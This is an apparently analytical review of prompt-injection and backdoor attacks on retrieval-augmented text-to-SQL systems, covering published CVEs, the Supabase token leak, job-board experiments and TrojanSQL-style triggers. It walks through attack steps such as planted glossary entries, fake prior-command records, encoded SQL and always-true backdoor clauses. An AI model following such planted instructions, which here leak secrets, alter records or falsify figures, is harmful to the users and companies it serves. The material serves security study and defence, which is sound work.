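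Research on RAG security has rarely examined attack paths that end in an action. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, catalogued 38 attacks from 43 publications. Poisoning was the largest group, with 16. They place one trust boundary where documents enter the system and another where retrieved passages enter the prompt. A text-to-SQL system has a further boundary where the model's output reaches the database. Their closest equivalent is an attack surface for agents that carry out actions, and none of the 38 attacks specifically targets it. This is partly because their search terms were about RAG and would have missed much of the work on SQL.

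### Borrowed privileges

The new paths are more dangerous when the person who wrote a text has fewer rights than the account that runs the query. This is called the confused deputy problem, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. It had the right to write to that file, and nothing in the request showed that it was now using this right for a user who didn't have it. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it has no way to keep their authority separate.

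Suppose that in the shop, Tom can edit the glossary but has no access to the managers' assistant or to customers' email addresses. He changes the definition of "best customers" to call for their email addresses too. When Dana asks the assistant who the best customers are, the query runs through the service account, which can read the whole `customers` table. The database would have rejected the same query from Tom, but his edit caused it to run with the service account's privileges.

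An attacker who can use the assistant directly might not need to plant instructions in the glossary. Wang and colleagues point out that when the assistant queries the database through a shared account, users can ask it for tables that their own logins couldn't open. Planted instructions are most useful to people who can write to a store the assistant reads but can't ask it questions, such as customers, and for requests that the assistant would refuse if the attacker made them directly.

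Running each query under the asker's own permissions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Genie works this way, so a planted entry can reach only the data the asker can access. A junior analyst's access is limited, but a finance director's may cover most of the company's data. Genie also ignores tables that nobody has attached to the agent, even if its instructions mention them, which further limits what planted text can reach. Computing power is still shared, because all queries run on the credentials of the author who configured the agent's computing resource. An entry that leads to needlessly heavy queries therefore uses up capacity under that author's credentials.

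Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise the program holding them to write to it. The compiler would write the statistics using its own capability and the debugging output using one the user supplied, so it could write that output only where the user had the right to. This works for a compiler because its programmers know which lines of code write the statistics and which write the user's output. A generated query can't be divided this way because the model produced the whole statement from all the text in the prompt, and nobody can say for certain which condition came from Dana's question and which from Tom's entry. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that developers can only reduce the risk from them, whereas they can repair a classical confused deputy.

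David C also recommends that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule taken from an online discussion between two developers. If the rule were applied strictly, a query written with a customer's ticket in the prompt could read only what that customer may see. A data agent looking for patterns across thousands of tickets could hardly work under this rule, so companies have a strong incentive not to apply it.

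### A stored entry gets many chances

An attacker who types a malicious question has to submit another one for each new attempt, whereas a malicious stored entry can take effect every time the system retrieves it. The entry can also sit unused for months. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same delay in assistants with long-term memory. A malicious web page writes a false payment address into the memory during one session, and the model repeats it in a later session that seems unrelated.

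Deleting the glossary entry may not end the attack. If the system saved example pairs while the entry gave a false definition of revenue, their SQL still contains that definition, and the model may copy it into new queries. Whoever cleans up has to find these pairs as well.

For a single question, the chance that planted text alters a query and the database runs it is the product of three probabilities:

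```
P(success) = P(retrieved)
           × P(SQL changed, given retrieval)
           × P(executed, given the change)
```

An attacker can raise the probability of retrieval by writing about something people often ask about, such as revenue, or by planting several versions of the text. The probability of retrieval is 1 for general instructions that go into every prompt. The probability that the SQL changes depends on the model, the wording and the other text in the prompt. The last probability depends on what the attacker wants. A validator like COGNI's would reject a command to delete a table, but not a valid SELECT that counts refunded orders as revenue.

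With invented values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108, or about 11% per question. If users ask 50 relevant questions and each is an independent trial, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.108)^50, or about 99.7%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the system puts the same entry in front of the same model and the same validator each time. The 0.4 might mean that the model follows the entry on 40% of occasions. It might instead mean that the attacker is 40% sure of having found wording that this model always follows. The single-question figure is the same in both cases, but the result over 50 questions is very different:

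| What varies from question to question | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|
| Retrieval, the model's response and the validator's decision | 99.7% |
| Retrieval only | 36% |
| Nothing | 10.8% |

In the middle row, the system is almost certain to retrieve the entry at some point, so the result is 0.4 × 0.9. In the last row, the first question determines the outcome for all 50.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment suggests how strong this dependence can be. They planted instructions in a concert review to try to make an assistant that read it request a forbidden web address, and ran ten trials on each of seven models. The experiment did not involve SQL. When the assistant's own instructions included a list of permitted addresses, Llama 3.3 70B followed the planted text all ten times and the other six models never did, so the pooled success rate of 14% came entirely from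 one model. Each model's trials ran within a single conversation, which may have made its responses more uniform than they would be across separate users.

An attacker who can see the results can revise an entry that fails, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Tracing the paths in a diagram of the system can show that a glossary entry can reach the SQL, but only tests on a running system can show how often it changes the SQL.

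### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term prompt injection, proposed a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it read private data and send it out.

A retrieval-augmented text-to-SQL system normally has access to private data, and most of the entry points in the table above can expose it to untrusted content. Systems vary much more in whether they can communicate with the outside. One that only displays a table to an employee has no obvious way to send data to a stranger. But Willison also counts loading an image or offering a link as outside communication, because a web address can carry stolen data to the server that receives the request. Data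 can also leave through the database itself. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes an assistant with write access that could copy secrets into a support ticket the attacker could read. An attacker who is also a user doesn't need an outside channel, because the answer appears on their own screen.

The trifecta is a good test for data theft, but Wang and colleagues also consider attackers who want to mislead users or exhaust the system's resources. In one of their examples, an agent finds a column comment with the instruction to use revenue as stored and a planted file with the instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule for choosing between them, follows the file and reports an inflated figure. This attack works on a system with no outside connection. So does a request to compare every customer with every similar one in a table of 30 million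 rows, which could mean checking some 450 trillion pairs.

Willison notes that vendors usually fixed the reported cases of theft by closing the route data could leave by. In a text-to-SQL system, that fix would protect the customer list but leave the false revenue figure in place. It also wouldn't prevent the deletion of records, which requires only untrusted text and an account with the right to delete.

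### Whether the weakness is new

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that such attacks mostly expose old weaknesses. They examined eight kinds of attack on web applications, including SQL injection, and concluded that the model "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself" but carries the attacker's influence to a component that accepts its output without enough checking. Their SQL example is the chatbot that Pedro and colleagues tested, whose database account could reach every table and run any kind of statement. Users could get the contents of the users table just by asking for them. Giving an account such broad privileges was bad practice long before language models, and the consequences are the same as those of ordinary SQL injection.

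This argument is strong. If the shop's service account has no right to delete orders, no glossary entry can make it delete them, even if the model follows the entry's instructions. Wang and colleagues present their eight vulnerabilities as products of the interaction between models and databases, but even they call the over-privileged shared account a well-known problem. They also compare another of the eight, in which someone combines several permitted totals to work out a private value, to an attack on older query systems.

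David C takes the opposite view and treats prompt injection as a new class of vulnerability, because developers cannot enforce a boundary between data and instructions inside a prompt. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text, but David C considers the comparison dangerous, since it encourages developers to expect an equally complete fix. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian concede part of this point, writing that prepared statements are not sufficient when the model generates the structure of the query, as it does in a text-to-SQL system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, takes a middle position, arguing that systems built on language models inherit the threats to ordinary software and add new ones through the model and its integration.

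Despite this disagreement, the practical advice is similar. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider controls in the application's code the most important because these don't depend on the model's compliance. David C also puts fixed safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. They differ mainly over what remains once those controls are in place.

Even if the account is read-only, the query runs with Dana's own permissions, and the SQL uses only approved columns, a false glossary entry can still change the shop's revenue figure from £62.00 to £77.50, and every conventional check will pass. Anyone who can edit a shared spreadsheet can also falsify its totals. However, a spreadsheet calculates only from what someone has entered as a formula, while a model may take its definition of revenue from a sentence in a customer's complaint.

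## Vulnerabilities and demonstrations reported in released products

In March 2026, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published details of a flaw in SQLBot, the open-source product whose glossary any logged-in user could change. An attacker who planted a glossary entry could even run commands on the database server. This flaw is the clearest case of the document-to-SQL path in a released product.

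The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-32622. CVE is a public catalogue of reported software flaws. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10 under a scheme called CVSS, where 7 or more counts as high and 9 or more as critical. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try one.

### SQLBot's glossary

The attack combined three flaws. SQLBot accepted glossary entries from an uploaded Excel file without checking whether the sender had permission to edit the glossary. It then stored each entry's description without checking the contents. Finally, it copied the description into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, without marking it as reference material. NVD calls this last flaw a lack of "semantic fencing".

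Suppose the shop runs SQLBot and Tom has an ordinary account. He uploads a description of "revenue" that contains a normal definition followed by an instruction to include a certain kind of statement in the SQL. When Dana asks for last month's revenue, SQLBot retrieves Tom's entry and puts it in the model's prompt among the developer's instructions. If the model includes the statement in its SQL, SQLBot sends it to PostgreSQL under SQLBot's service account.

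NVD's example of such a statement is a form of PostgreSQL's COPY command. COPY normally moves rows between a table and a file, but this form starts another program on the server and passes the rows to it. PostgreSQL reserves this form for superusers and logins with a special privilege, so the attack also requires SQLBot to connect through one of these accounts.

With such an account, the attacker's commands run as `postgres`, the operating-system user that runs the database. This user can read the files where PostgreSQL stores its tables. Table privileges and row-level security do not prevent this, because they apply only to queries that go through the database.

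GitHub, which supplied the catalogue entry, scored the flaw 8.6 under CVSS 4.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-32622* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists every SQLBot release from 1.0.0 to 1.5.0 as affected. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

### Two other routes to the same server

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, published in May 2026, SQLBot up to version 1.7.0 put the user's question into the prompt unfiltered and ran the resulting SQL without checking it. Any logged-in user could therefore try to make the model write harmful SQL through the question alone. The developers fixed this in version 1.7.1.

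A planted glossary entry still had advantages for an attacker. It lasted beyond a single question and made the attacker harder to trace. A log of questions would contain Dana's harmless request for revenue just before the attack, but nothing from Tom.

According to the later entry, version 1.7.0 still ran the model's SQL unchecked, so the fix in 1.6.0 can't have included a general check on the SQL. It must have changed who could write to the glossary, what the glossary could contain, or how its text entered the prompt. An employee authorized to edit the glossary may therefore still have been able to plant harmful text there until 1.7.1, if the wording got past any new filter.

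NVD's *CVE-2026-32950 Detail* describes a third flaw in SQLBot, an ordinary SQL injection in the code that handles uploaded Excel files. The flaw didn't involve the language model. SQLBot used each sheet's name as a table name and inserted it directly into a COPY statement, so a crafted name could change the statement's structure. Even a user with the lowest privileges could run commands on the server, copy sensitive files and take over the database.

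| Flaw | What the attacker writes | What the model does | Score (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32622 | A glossary entry | Follows the entry when it writes SQL | 8.6 | 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-32950 | The name of an Excel sheet | Nothing | 8.6 | 1.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-33324 | The question | Follows the question when it writes SQL | 9.4 | 1.7.1 |

All three flaws can lead to commands running on the database server, but they need different fixes. A developer can remove the Excel flaw completely by having the program choose the table name, so that no sheet name can alter the SQL statement. No change to the prompt can completely fix the glossary flaw, because the model has to use the description to write the SQL.

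### Langroid and text returned by the database

The best-documented case of the row-to-SQL path is in Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models. Its SQLChatAgent component answers questions by writing and running SQL, and before version 0.63.0 it ran whatever the model wrote. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25879 Detail* (2026), an attacker could influence the SQL through the conversation or "indirectly via data returned to the LLM". At the shop, that data could be a customer's support ticket.

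As with SQLBot, the damage depends on the database login's privileges. PostgreSQL, MySQL and Microsoft SQL Server all have features that let a sufficiently privileged login run programs or access files on the server. If the agent uses such a login, the attacker may be able to take over the server.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) scores the flaw 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and includes a demonstration. The tester typed a request that hid the SQL in an encoded string and described the task as a software test. The model, DeepSeek-V3, decoded the string and passed the SQL to the PostgreSQL database, which ran a harmless system command.

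The demonstration shows that the attack works when someone types it. It didn't involve returned rows, and it connected as `postgres`, the default name of PostgreSQL's superuser login. The evidence for the indirect path is the program's code, which adds each query's result to the conversation that the model reads before writing more SQL. A customer's text can therefore reach the model, but GitLab's report doesn't show how often the model would follow instructions in it.

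#### Three more repairs

Langroid's developers responded by adding a parser that rejects any statement that isn't a SELECT and a list of forbidden patterns that blocks functions known to be dangerous. Application developers who trust their users can switch these checks off. The checks closed the original route, but other researchers soon found gaps in them.

A SELECT statement can call functions as well as read tables, and some of PostgreSQL's functions read files on the server. Langroid's list named several of these but missed others that do much the same thing. OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026) describes a test in which the tester tried five unlisted functions, and all five got past both checks. Four of the queries then ran on a real PostgreSQL database, and one returned the contents of a file the tester had placed there. With a superuser login, an attacker could read any file accessible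 to the database's operating-system user, including saved passwords and encryption keys.

The tester gave the queries directly to a copy of Langroid's checking code, without using a language model, arguing that the check depends only on the SQL. This is a reasonable way to test a filter and makes the result easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether a model would write such a query after reading a planted ticket. OSV lists four possible sources of such text: the user's message, the results of other tools, retrieved documents and rows from the agent's own database.

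The developers extended the list, but within days another gap appeared. PostgreSQL accepts the same function call in several written forms, and the new patterns matched only the usual one. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54760 Detail*, the other forms still counted as SELECT statements, so an attacker could again read files from the server.

Langroid also has an agent for Neo4j, a graph database, which stores records as a network of linked items. The first repair didn't cover this agent, which still ran every query the model wrote in Cypher, Neo4j's query language. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55615 Detail*, an attacker could influence those queries through material the agent retrieves. The attacker could then read or destroy all the data in the graph and, on some configurations, run commands on the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-55615* (2026) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.2.

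| Published | Agent | What was wrong | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | SQL | No check on the model's SQL | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | 0.63.0 |
| 2 July 2026 | SQL | The list missed some file-reading functions | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.64.0 |
| 9 July 2026 | SQL | The list missed other ways of writing the same calls | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.65.1 |
| 9 July 2026 | Neo4j | No check on the model's Cypher | 9.2 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.65.5 |

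Langroid thus needed four repairs in about six weeks. The list failed both times because a list of forbidden patterns has to anticipate every dangerous function and every way of writing it, and an attacker needs to find only one omission. A database login without permission to read files would have blocked both attacks, whatever the list contained.

### Vanna and its charts

The danger of running a model's output was already public in 2024, when researchers at the software security company JFrog reported a flaw in the chart-drawing feature of Vanna, the text-to-SQL tool that saves successful queries for reuse. They write in *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) that they had expected to find a disastrous SQL injection.

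After Vanna ran a query, it prompted the model again to write Python code for a chart of the results, and then ran that code. The second prompt contained the user's question and the SQL query. An attacker who could insert an instruction into either might therefore be able to run Python code of their choosing on the machine that hosted Vanna.

The researchers first told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh. It did, but Vanna passed its response to the database as SQL, which caused a syntax error. To get past this step, they asked for a valid SELECT statement that returned a piece of text containing an instruction for the model that would write the chart code. The instruction reached the second prompt as part of the SQL, the model followed it, and Vanna ran code that listed the files in the current directory.

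The SQL in this attack read no table and changed nothing, and a rule allowing only SELECT statements would have let it through. It only carried text from one prompt to the next. The same could happen in any system where a later prompt includes an earlier query.

JFrog's researchers typed their attack into Vanna as a question. Vanna's first prompt included an instruction for the model to repeat a previous answer exactly if the same question came up again. An attacker who could plant an example pair might therefore have delivered the same text through retrieval, though JFrog doesn't report testing this.

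NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024) confirms that the chart feature was on by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-561* (2026) has the same description. It scores the flaw 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, and lists 0.5.5 as the last affected version. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog with a guide to safer installation.

Vanna AI's *Vanna 2.0.0* (2025) announced a complete rewrite of Vanna in November 2025. Each request in the new version carries the user's identity, so the system can filter queries by that user's permissions. This addresses the problem of the shared service account. However, the new version kept the old code for customers who hadn't yet moved over, and another report in March 2026 concerned that code.

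INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4513* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes SQL injection through the old `ask` function in Vanna versions up to 2.0.2. The finder, known as Goku, reports that Vanna runs all the SQL the model writes without filtering it. In *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 SQL Injection*, Goku (2026) concedes that this may be a deliberate design choice, but warns that on an Oracle database it could let an attacker run commands on the server. INCIBE notes that a working attack is public and that the vendor never replied. Eight days after the entry appeared, the owner archived the project (Vanna AI, *Vanna 2.0*). The repository is now read-only, so companies that still use the old function can't expect a fix there.

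### LlamaIndex's two database flaws

LlamaIndex, a widely used framework for connecting language models to data, had one flaw on each side of a retrieval-augmented text-to-SQL system. The first was in SQL generation. OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024) lists five components that, when asked in plain English to drop a table of students, would generate SQL that did so. The attacker needed no trick, because the model did what the user asked. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and affected versions up to 0.9.34.

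OSV lists no fixed version. In LlamaIndex's documentation, *Structured Data* warns that running arbitrary SQL can be a security risk and recommends restricted roles, read-only databases and sandboxing (running the software in an isolated environment). Leaving these precautions to whoever builds the application is defensible for a framework, since some applications do need to delete tables, but it makes safety depend on each developer reading the warning and acting on it.

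The second flaw was in retrieval. LlamaIndex has connectors for many vector stores, some of which use SQL. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025), several connectors were open to SQL injection, which could let an attacker read or change other users' data, depending on how the application used the connectors. AppSec Adventures' *Critical SQL Injection in LlamaIndex (CVE-2025-1793)* lists eight stores with affected connectors, including ClickHouse, Couchbase and OracleDB. This flaw also scored 9.8, and the developers fixed it in version 0.12.28.

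AppSec Adventures describes how a language model could make this old kind of flaw easier to reach. A user asks for something in ordinary language, the model extracts a value from the request, and the connector concatenates that value into a command to delete records. The attacker does not need to find the field the connector reads, because the model fills it in. A developer who secured every query against the company's main database could still miss this one, because a vector store looks like part of the search function.

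### Trend Micro's test assistant

Security companies have also staged complete attacks to see what happens once planted text reaches a model. Sean Park, a researcher at Trend Micro, built a test assistant called Pandora for this purpose in 2025. It isn't a released product, but it follows the usual steps from question to SQL to written summary. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* uses data from Chinook, a public sample database that contains both customers' own records and restricted employee information.

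In the first attack, a customer tried to get the employee records. Pandora's prompts prohibited this, and a direct request failed. The customer then wrote a series of invented questions and answers, which worked much like example pairs. They placed the customer's name alongside the restricted tables and repeated the claim that all the data contained that name. The model followed the pattern and wrote the query. The attack succeeded because only the prompts enforced the restriction, and the database login could read the employee table.

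The second attack started with text planted in a customer's record, such as in the delivery instructions. When an employee asked Pandora for the customer's purchases, the database returned the planted text with them, and the final prompt passed it to the model. The model ignored the purchases and wrote an email to staff that posed as a security update from the IT department and linked to a malicious site. This attack works only if the assistant can send email, which Park notes is a common feature of customer-service tools.

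The third attack, vector store poisoning, is the closest to the subject of retrieval. Pandora kept a store of titles with their content, so that it could answer a similar request without starting again. An attack on the shop would follow the same steps:

1. A customer submits a post titled "Returning a broken lamp", with instructions to the model hidden in the text.
2. The system finds no such title in its store. It computes an embedding for the title and saves it with the whole post.
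3. Weeks later, another customer asks how to send back a damaged lamp. The title is close in meaning to the question, so the search returns the planted post.
4. The system puts the title and the text into the final prompt, and the model follows the instructions instead of summarising the post.

The embedding represents only the title, so an attacker can choose an innocent title that matches a common question and put anything in the body without making retrieval less likely.

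In Park's version, the planted text reaches the model that writes the answer and doesn't change the SQL. Park lists data theft and unauthorised commands as possible consequences, but the model could cause these only if it had other tools or wrote another query. The article demonstrates the attacks through examples but doesn't report how often they succeed.

Trend Micro returned to the subject in 2026 with a series on agents connected to databases. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which planted text makes an agent use its approved tools against the person or company it serves, as in the confused deputy problem. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports staged cases in which the text arrived in a support ticket or a passport image. The agent converts the image into text, so an attack can enter through a file as well as through text typed into a form.

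### The Supabase support ticket

The best-known demonstration on a released product was in 2025 on Supabase, a hosted service built on PostgreSQL. The security company General Analysis set up a support system much like the imaginary shop's, and Willison's post about it brought it wide attention. An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. A developer later asked Cursor, a coding tool with an assistant connected to the database, to show the latest tickets. The assistant read the instructions, fetched secret access tokens from another table, and wrote them into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker could read them.

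The support staff's login couldn't read the tokens, but the developer's assistant could because it connected with a role that bypasses row-level security. The assistant also had write permission, which made it possible to exfiltrate the tokens.

Supabase's engineers replied that they had started encouraging customers to use read-only connections. They had also wrapped query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions found there. They said the published attack no longer worked in their tests, but claimed only to have reduced the risk. The read-only connection is the more dependable measure, because an assistant that can't write to the database can't copy tokens into a ticket, however the attacker words the request. The assistant could still show the tokens to the developer or pass them to another tool.

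### Evidence of real attacks

These reports establish that the attack paths exist, and in several cases that someone demonstrated a complete attack, but they contain much less about real attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records the exploitation status of many catalogue entries. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25879* lists the original Langroid flaw as proof of concept, meaning that someone has published a demonstration but CISA has no confirmed attack. MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) gives the same status for the flaw in the LlamaIndex connectors, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) shows that the flaw is not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

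An attack of this kind could easily go unnoticed. TrendAI points out that the text passing through a firewall looks harmless, and that the agent reads only tables the database's access controls allow it to read. A company might find a strange query in its logs months later and take it for a model's mistake. TrendAI sells security products and has an interest in stressing hidden threats, but its technical point is sound. The absence of confirmed attacks is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, but it is also no reason to think they are common.

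Nobody can work out how common the weakness is by counting CVE entries. Every product with a CVE number here is open source, so researchers can inspect it freely. The operator of a hosted service can often repair a flaw for all its customers at once without publishing an entry. The categories assigned to entries also make counting harder. GitHub filed SQLBot's question flaw under SQL injection but put the glossary flaw under broader headings, such as command injection and missing authorisation, so a search for SQL injection would miss the glossary flaw.

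Whether a flaw gets a catalogue entry can depend on opinion. LlamaIndex's documentation describes arbitrary SQL execution as a known risk of the feature, while the catalogue lists it as a critical vulnerability. Severity scores also vary. SQLBot, Vanna and LlamaIndex all ran model-generated SQL without checking it, but SQLBot's flaw scored 9.4 and Vanna's 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, while LlamaIndex's scored 9.8 under the older version 3.

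GitHub and NVD rated the SQLBot glossary flaw differently. GitHub's assessment assumes the flaw has no effect on the database's availability. Akaoma's *CVE-2026-32622 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* shows that NVD later rated that effect as high, which is more plausible, since someone who can run commands as `postgres` can also shut the database down. The overall score hardly changed because NVD used the older scoring scheme. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-32622* lists it as 8.8.

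A company can judge its risk better from its own configuration than from the severity score. The worst outcomes in SQLBot and Langroid required a database login that could start programs or read files on the server. NVD and OSV list the affected versions, but not how many companies installed them or what kind of login those companies used.

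## Experiments with malicious questions, stored rows and tampered models

The flaws in SQLBot and Langroid show that planted or typed text can reach a live database, but not how often such attacks succeed. To measure that, researchers have to repeat attacks under known conditions. Most early experiments tested only the part of the system that writes SQL, without a glossary or document search.

Researchers published the first such experiments in November 2022, with a conference version the next year. They got the text-to-SQL components of six commercial applications to produce malicious code that could leak data or disable a service. They also tampered with four open-source models so that a hidden trigger in the input would make them write harmful SQL. The trigger worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before.

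### A job board with a database assistant

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a small job board for *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, with a chatbot that answered questions from two tables, users and job postings. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for language-model applications. Its database account could run any statement on any table. The hypothetical attacker could use the chatbot and post jobs, but had not seen the code or the schema.

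The researchers tested two versions of the chatbot, one that ran a single SQL query per question and an agent that could run several. They ran each attack 20 times.

| Attack | Where the text comes from | Success, single query | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the users table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Write despite a ban in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
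| Read another user's data despite a ban | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Give a later user a false answer | Job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Change a record during a later user's question | Job posting | Not possible | 100% |

The top three attacks needed no skill, since LangChain's standard prompt contained no restrictions and the model wrote whatever SQL the user asked for. Pedro and colleagues then added a ban on changing the database. A direct request to ignore the instructions and delete the users table now failed, but it succeeded when the attacker also gave the model a new role and added a fake record of the same command having already run, copying the layout of LangChain's own prompt. They attribute the result to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. Trend Micro's test on Pandora exploited the same tendency with made-up questions and answers.

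The ban on reading other people's data was even easier to bypass. The application gave the model the logged-in user's identity and instructed it to return only that user's records. When the attacker claimed to be somebody else, the model wrote a query for that person's records.

The 100% figures are a poor guide to how many attempts an attacker would need. The researchers refined a prompt until it worked and only then repeated it, with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0. Twenty runs under those conditions are close to one trial. A set of 361 prompts that testers wrote against the same job board gives a better indication. Only 75 of them, about 21%, achieved one of the four attacks on the restricted chatbot. An attacker who can keep trying will still succeed quickly, but one who plants a single job posting and can't see the result may not.

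### Why one query per question blocks some attacks

In the first of the two attacks through a job posting, the posting's description contained an instruction to report that there were no jobs. When another user asked about vacancies, the query returned the posting and the chatbot repeated the false answer. The attack failed in 40% of runs on the agent. In those runs, the chatbot either left the posting out or listed it with the others.

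The more serious attack aimed to take over an account. The planted text contained instructions for the agent to replace the victim's email address with the attacker's, then run a harmless query and answer the original question normally. The attacker could then have a password reset sent to the new address. The user whose question triggered the attack would see only a list of jobs.

The single-query chatbot can't carry out this attack because of the order in which its program works:

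```
Single query:  question -> SQL -> rows -> answer
Agent:         question -> SQL -> rows -> SQL -> rows -> answer
```

The planted text enters the prompt with the rows. In the single-query version, the program has already run its only query by then, and it treats whatever the model writes next as the answer. If the model writes a command to change an email address, the user just sees the command on the screen. In the agent version, the program recognises the same command as a query and sends it to the database.

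This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it only stops returned rows from influencing the SQL. They can still influence the answer, so the false report about vacancies still works. A user's harmful request can also still succeed, because the one permitted query can delete a table.

### Other models and real applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other language models. Two, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run as agents. Every attack worked on GPT-4 and Vicuna, and on a later version of GPT-3.5. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the planted posting changed the victim's email address, but the model then revealed the attack in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, so a more capable model might have completed the attack.

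The researchers then tested five open-source applications, which they found by searching GitHub for code that used the relevant frameworks and favouring popular projects. They ran the applications on their own machines to avoid harming anyone. Two hired security analysts each had up to three hours per application. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to write attacks automatically. They trained it further on examples drawn from the 361 prompts against the job board, including failed ones that resembled the successes, and on reworded copies. They gave the model 40 attempts at each attack.

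| Application | Model | Typed command changes data | Stored row falsifies the answer | Stored row changes data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataherald | GPT-4 | Not applicable | Analysts only | Not applicable |
| Streamlit agent (SQL) | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Neither |
| | GPT-4 | Both | Analysts only | Analysts only |
| Streamlit agent (MRKL) | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Both |
| | GPT-4 | Analysts only | Analysts only | Analysts only |
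| qabot | GPT-3.5 | Both | Both | Both |
| | GPT-4 | Analysts only | Analysts only | Analysts only |
| Na2SQL | GPT-3.5 | Both | Analysts only | Not applicable |
| | GPT-4 | Both | Analysts only | Not applicable |

"Both" means that the analysts and the generator each found a working attack. Dataherald's code rejects any SQL that changes data, which rules out two of the three attacks. Na2SQL runs only one query per question, so the last attack does not work on it.

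The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations, failing only on an application that kept crashing for unrelated reasons. The generator succeeded in 11. It succeeded in 9 of 11 combinations against GPT-3.5 but only 2 of 12 against GPT-4, both with typed commands, while the analysts succeeded in all 12 against GPT-4. GPT-4's resistance to automated attacks therefore gave no protection against a person with a few hours to spend, and Pedro and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it.

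A tick in such a table requires only one success, so it shows that an application is vulnerable but not how often the attack works. Some results may also not apply to current products, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long superseded and a prompt that worked on them may fail on their successors. Results that depend on program structure, such as Na2SQL's immunity to the multi-step attack, should hold for any model. Wang and colleagues have since attacked data agents built on newer models.

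### Models with a hidden trigger

In all these experiments, nobody had tampered with the model. A company that downloads an SQL model from a public site must also trust whoever trained it. That person may have built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

To make a tampered model, an attacker copies some ordinary training examples, each a question with its correct SQL, and adds a trigger to each copied question, such as a second question mark, and a harmful clause to its SQL. After fine-tuning on the originals and the altered copies, the model writes correct SQL for normal questions and adds the harmful clause when a question contains the trigger.

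One such clause is a condition that is always true. Suppose someone at the shop asks for customer 1's shipped orders. A clean model writes:

```sql
SELECT id, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 1 AND status = 'shipped';
```

With the trigger in the question, a backdoored model might write:

```sql
SELECT id, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 1 AND status = 'shipped'
   OR customer_id != 0;
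```

The symbol `!=` means "is not equal to". SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it passes the original test or if its customer number is not 0.

| id | total | Original test | `customer_id != 0` | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40.00 | True | True | Yes |
| 102 | 15.50 | False | True | Yes |
| 103 | 22.00 | True | True | Yes |
| 104 | 60.00 | False | True | Yes |

The user gets all four orders. If the user had asked for the total, the answer would have been £137.50 instead of £62.00. The query is a valid SELECT on a permitted table, and it contains nothing as conspicuous as `1 = 1`. A row-level policy would still hide rows the login has no permission to read.

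In *TrojanSQL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used conditions of this kind, triggered by rare letter pairs such as "tq" in the question. In their second attack, the question ends with a fluent phrase asking for something private, and the model adds a UNION, which appends another query's rows to the result. At the shop, a list of order totals might continue with customers' email addresses.

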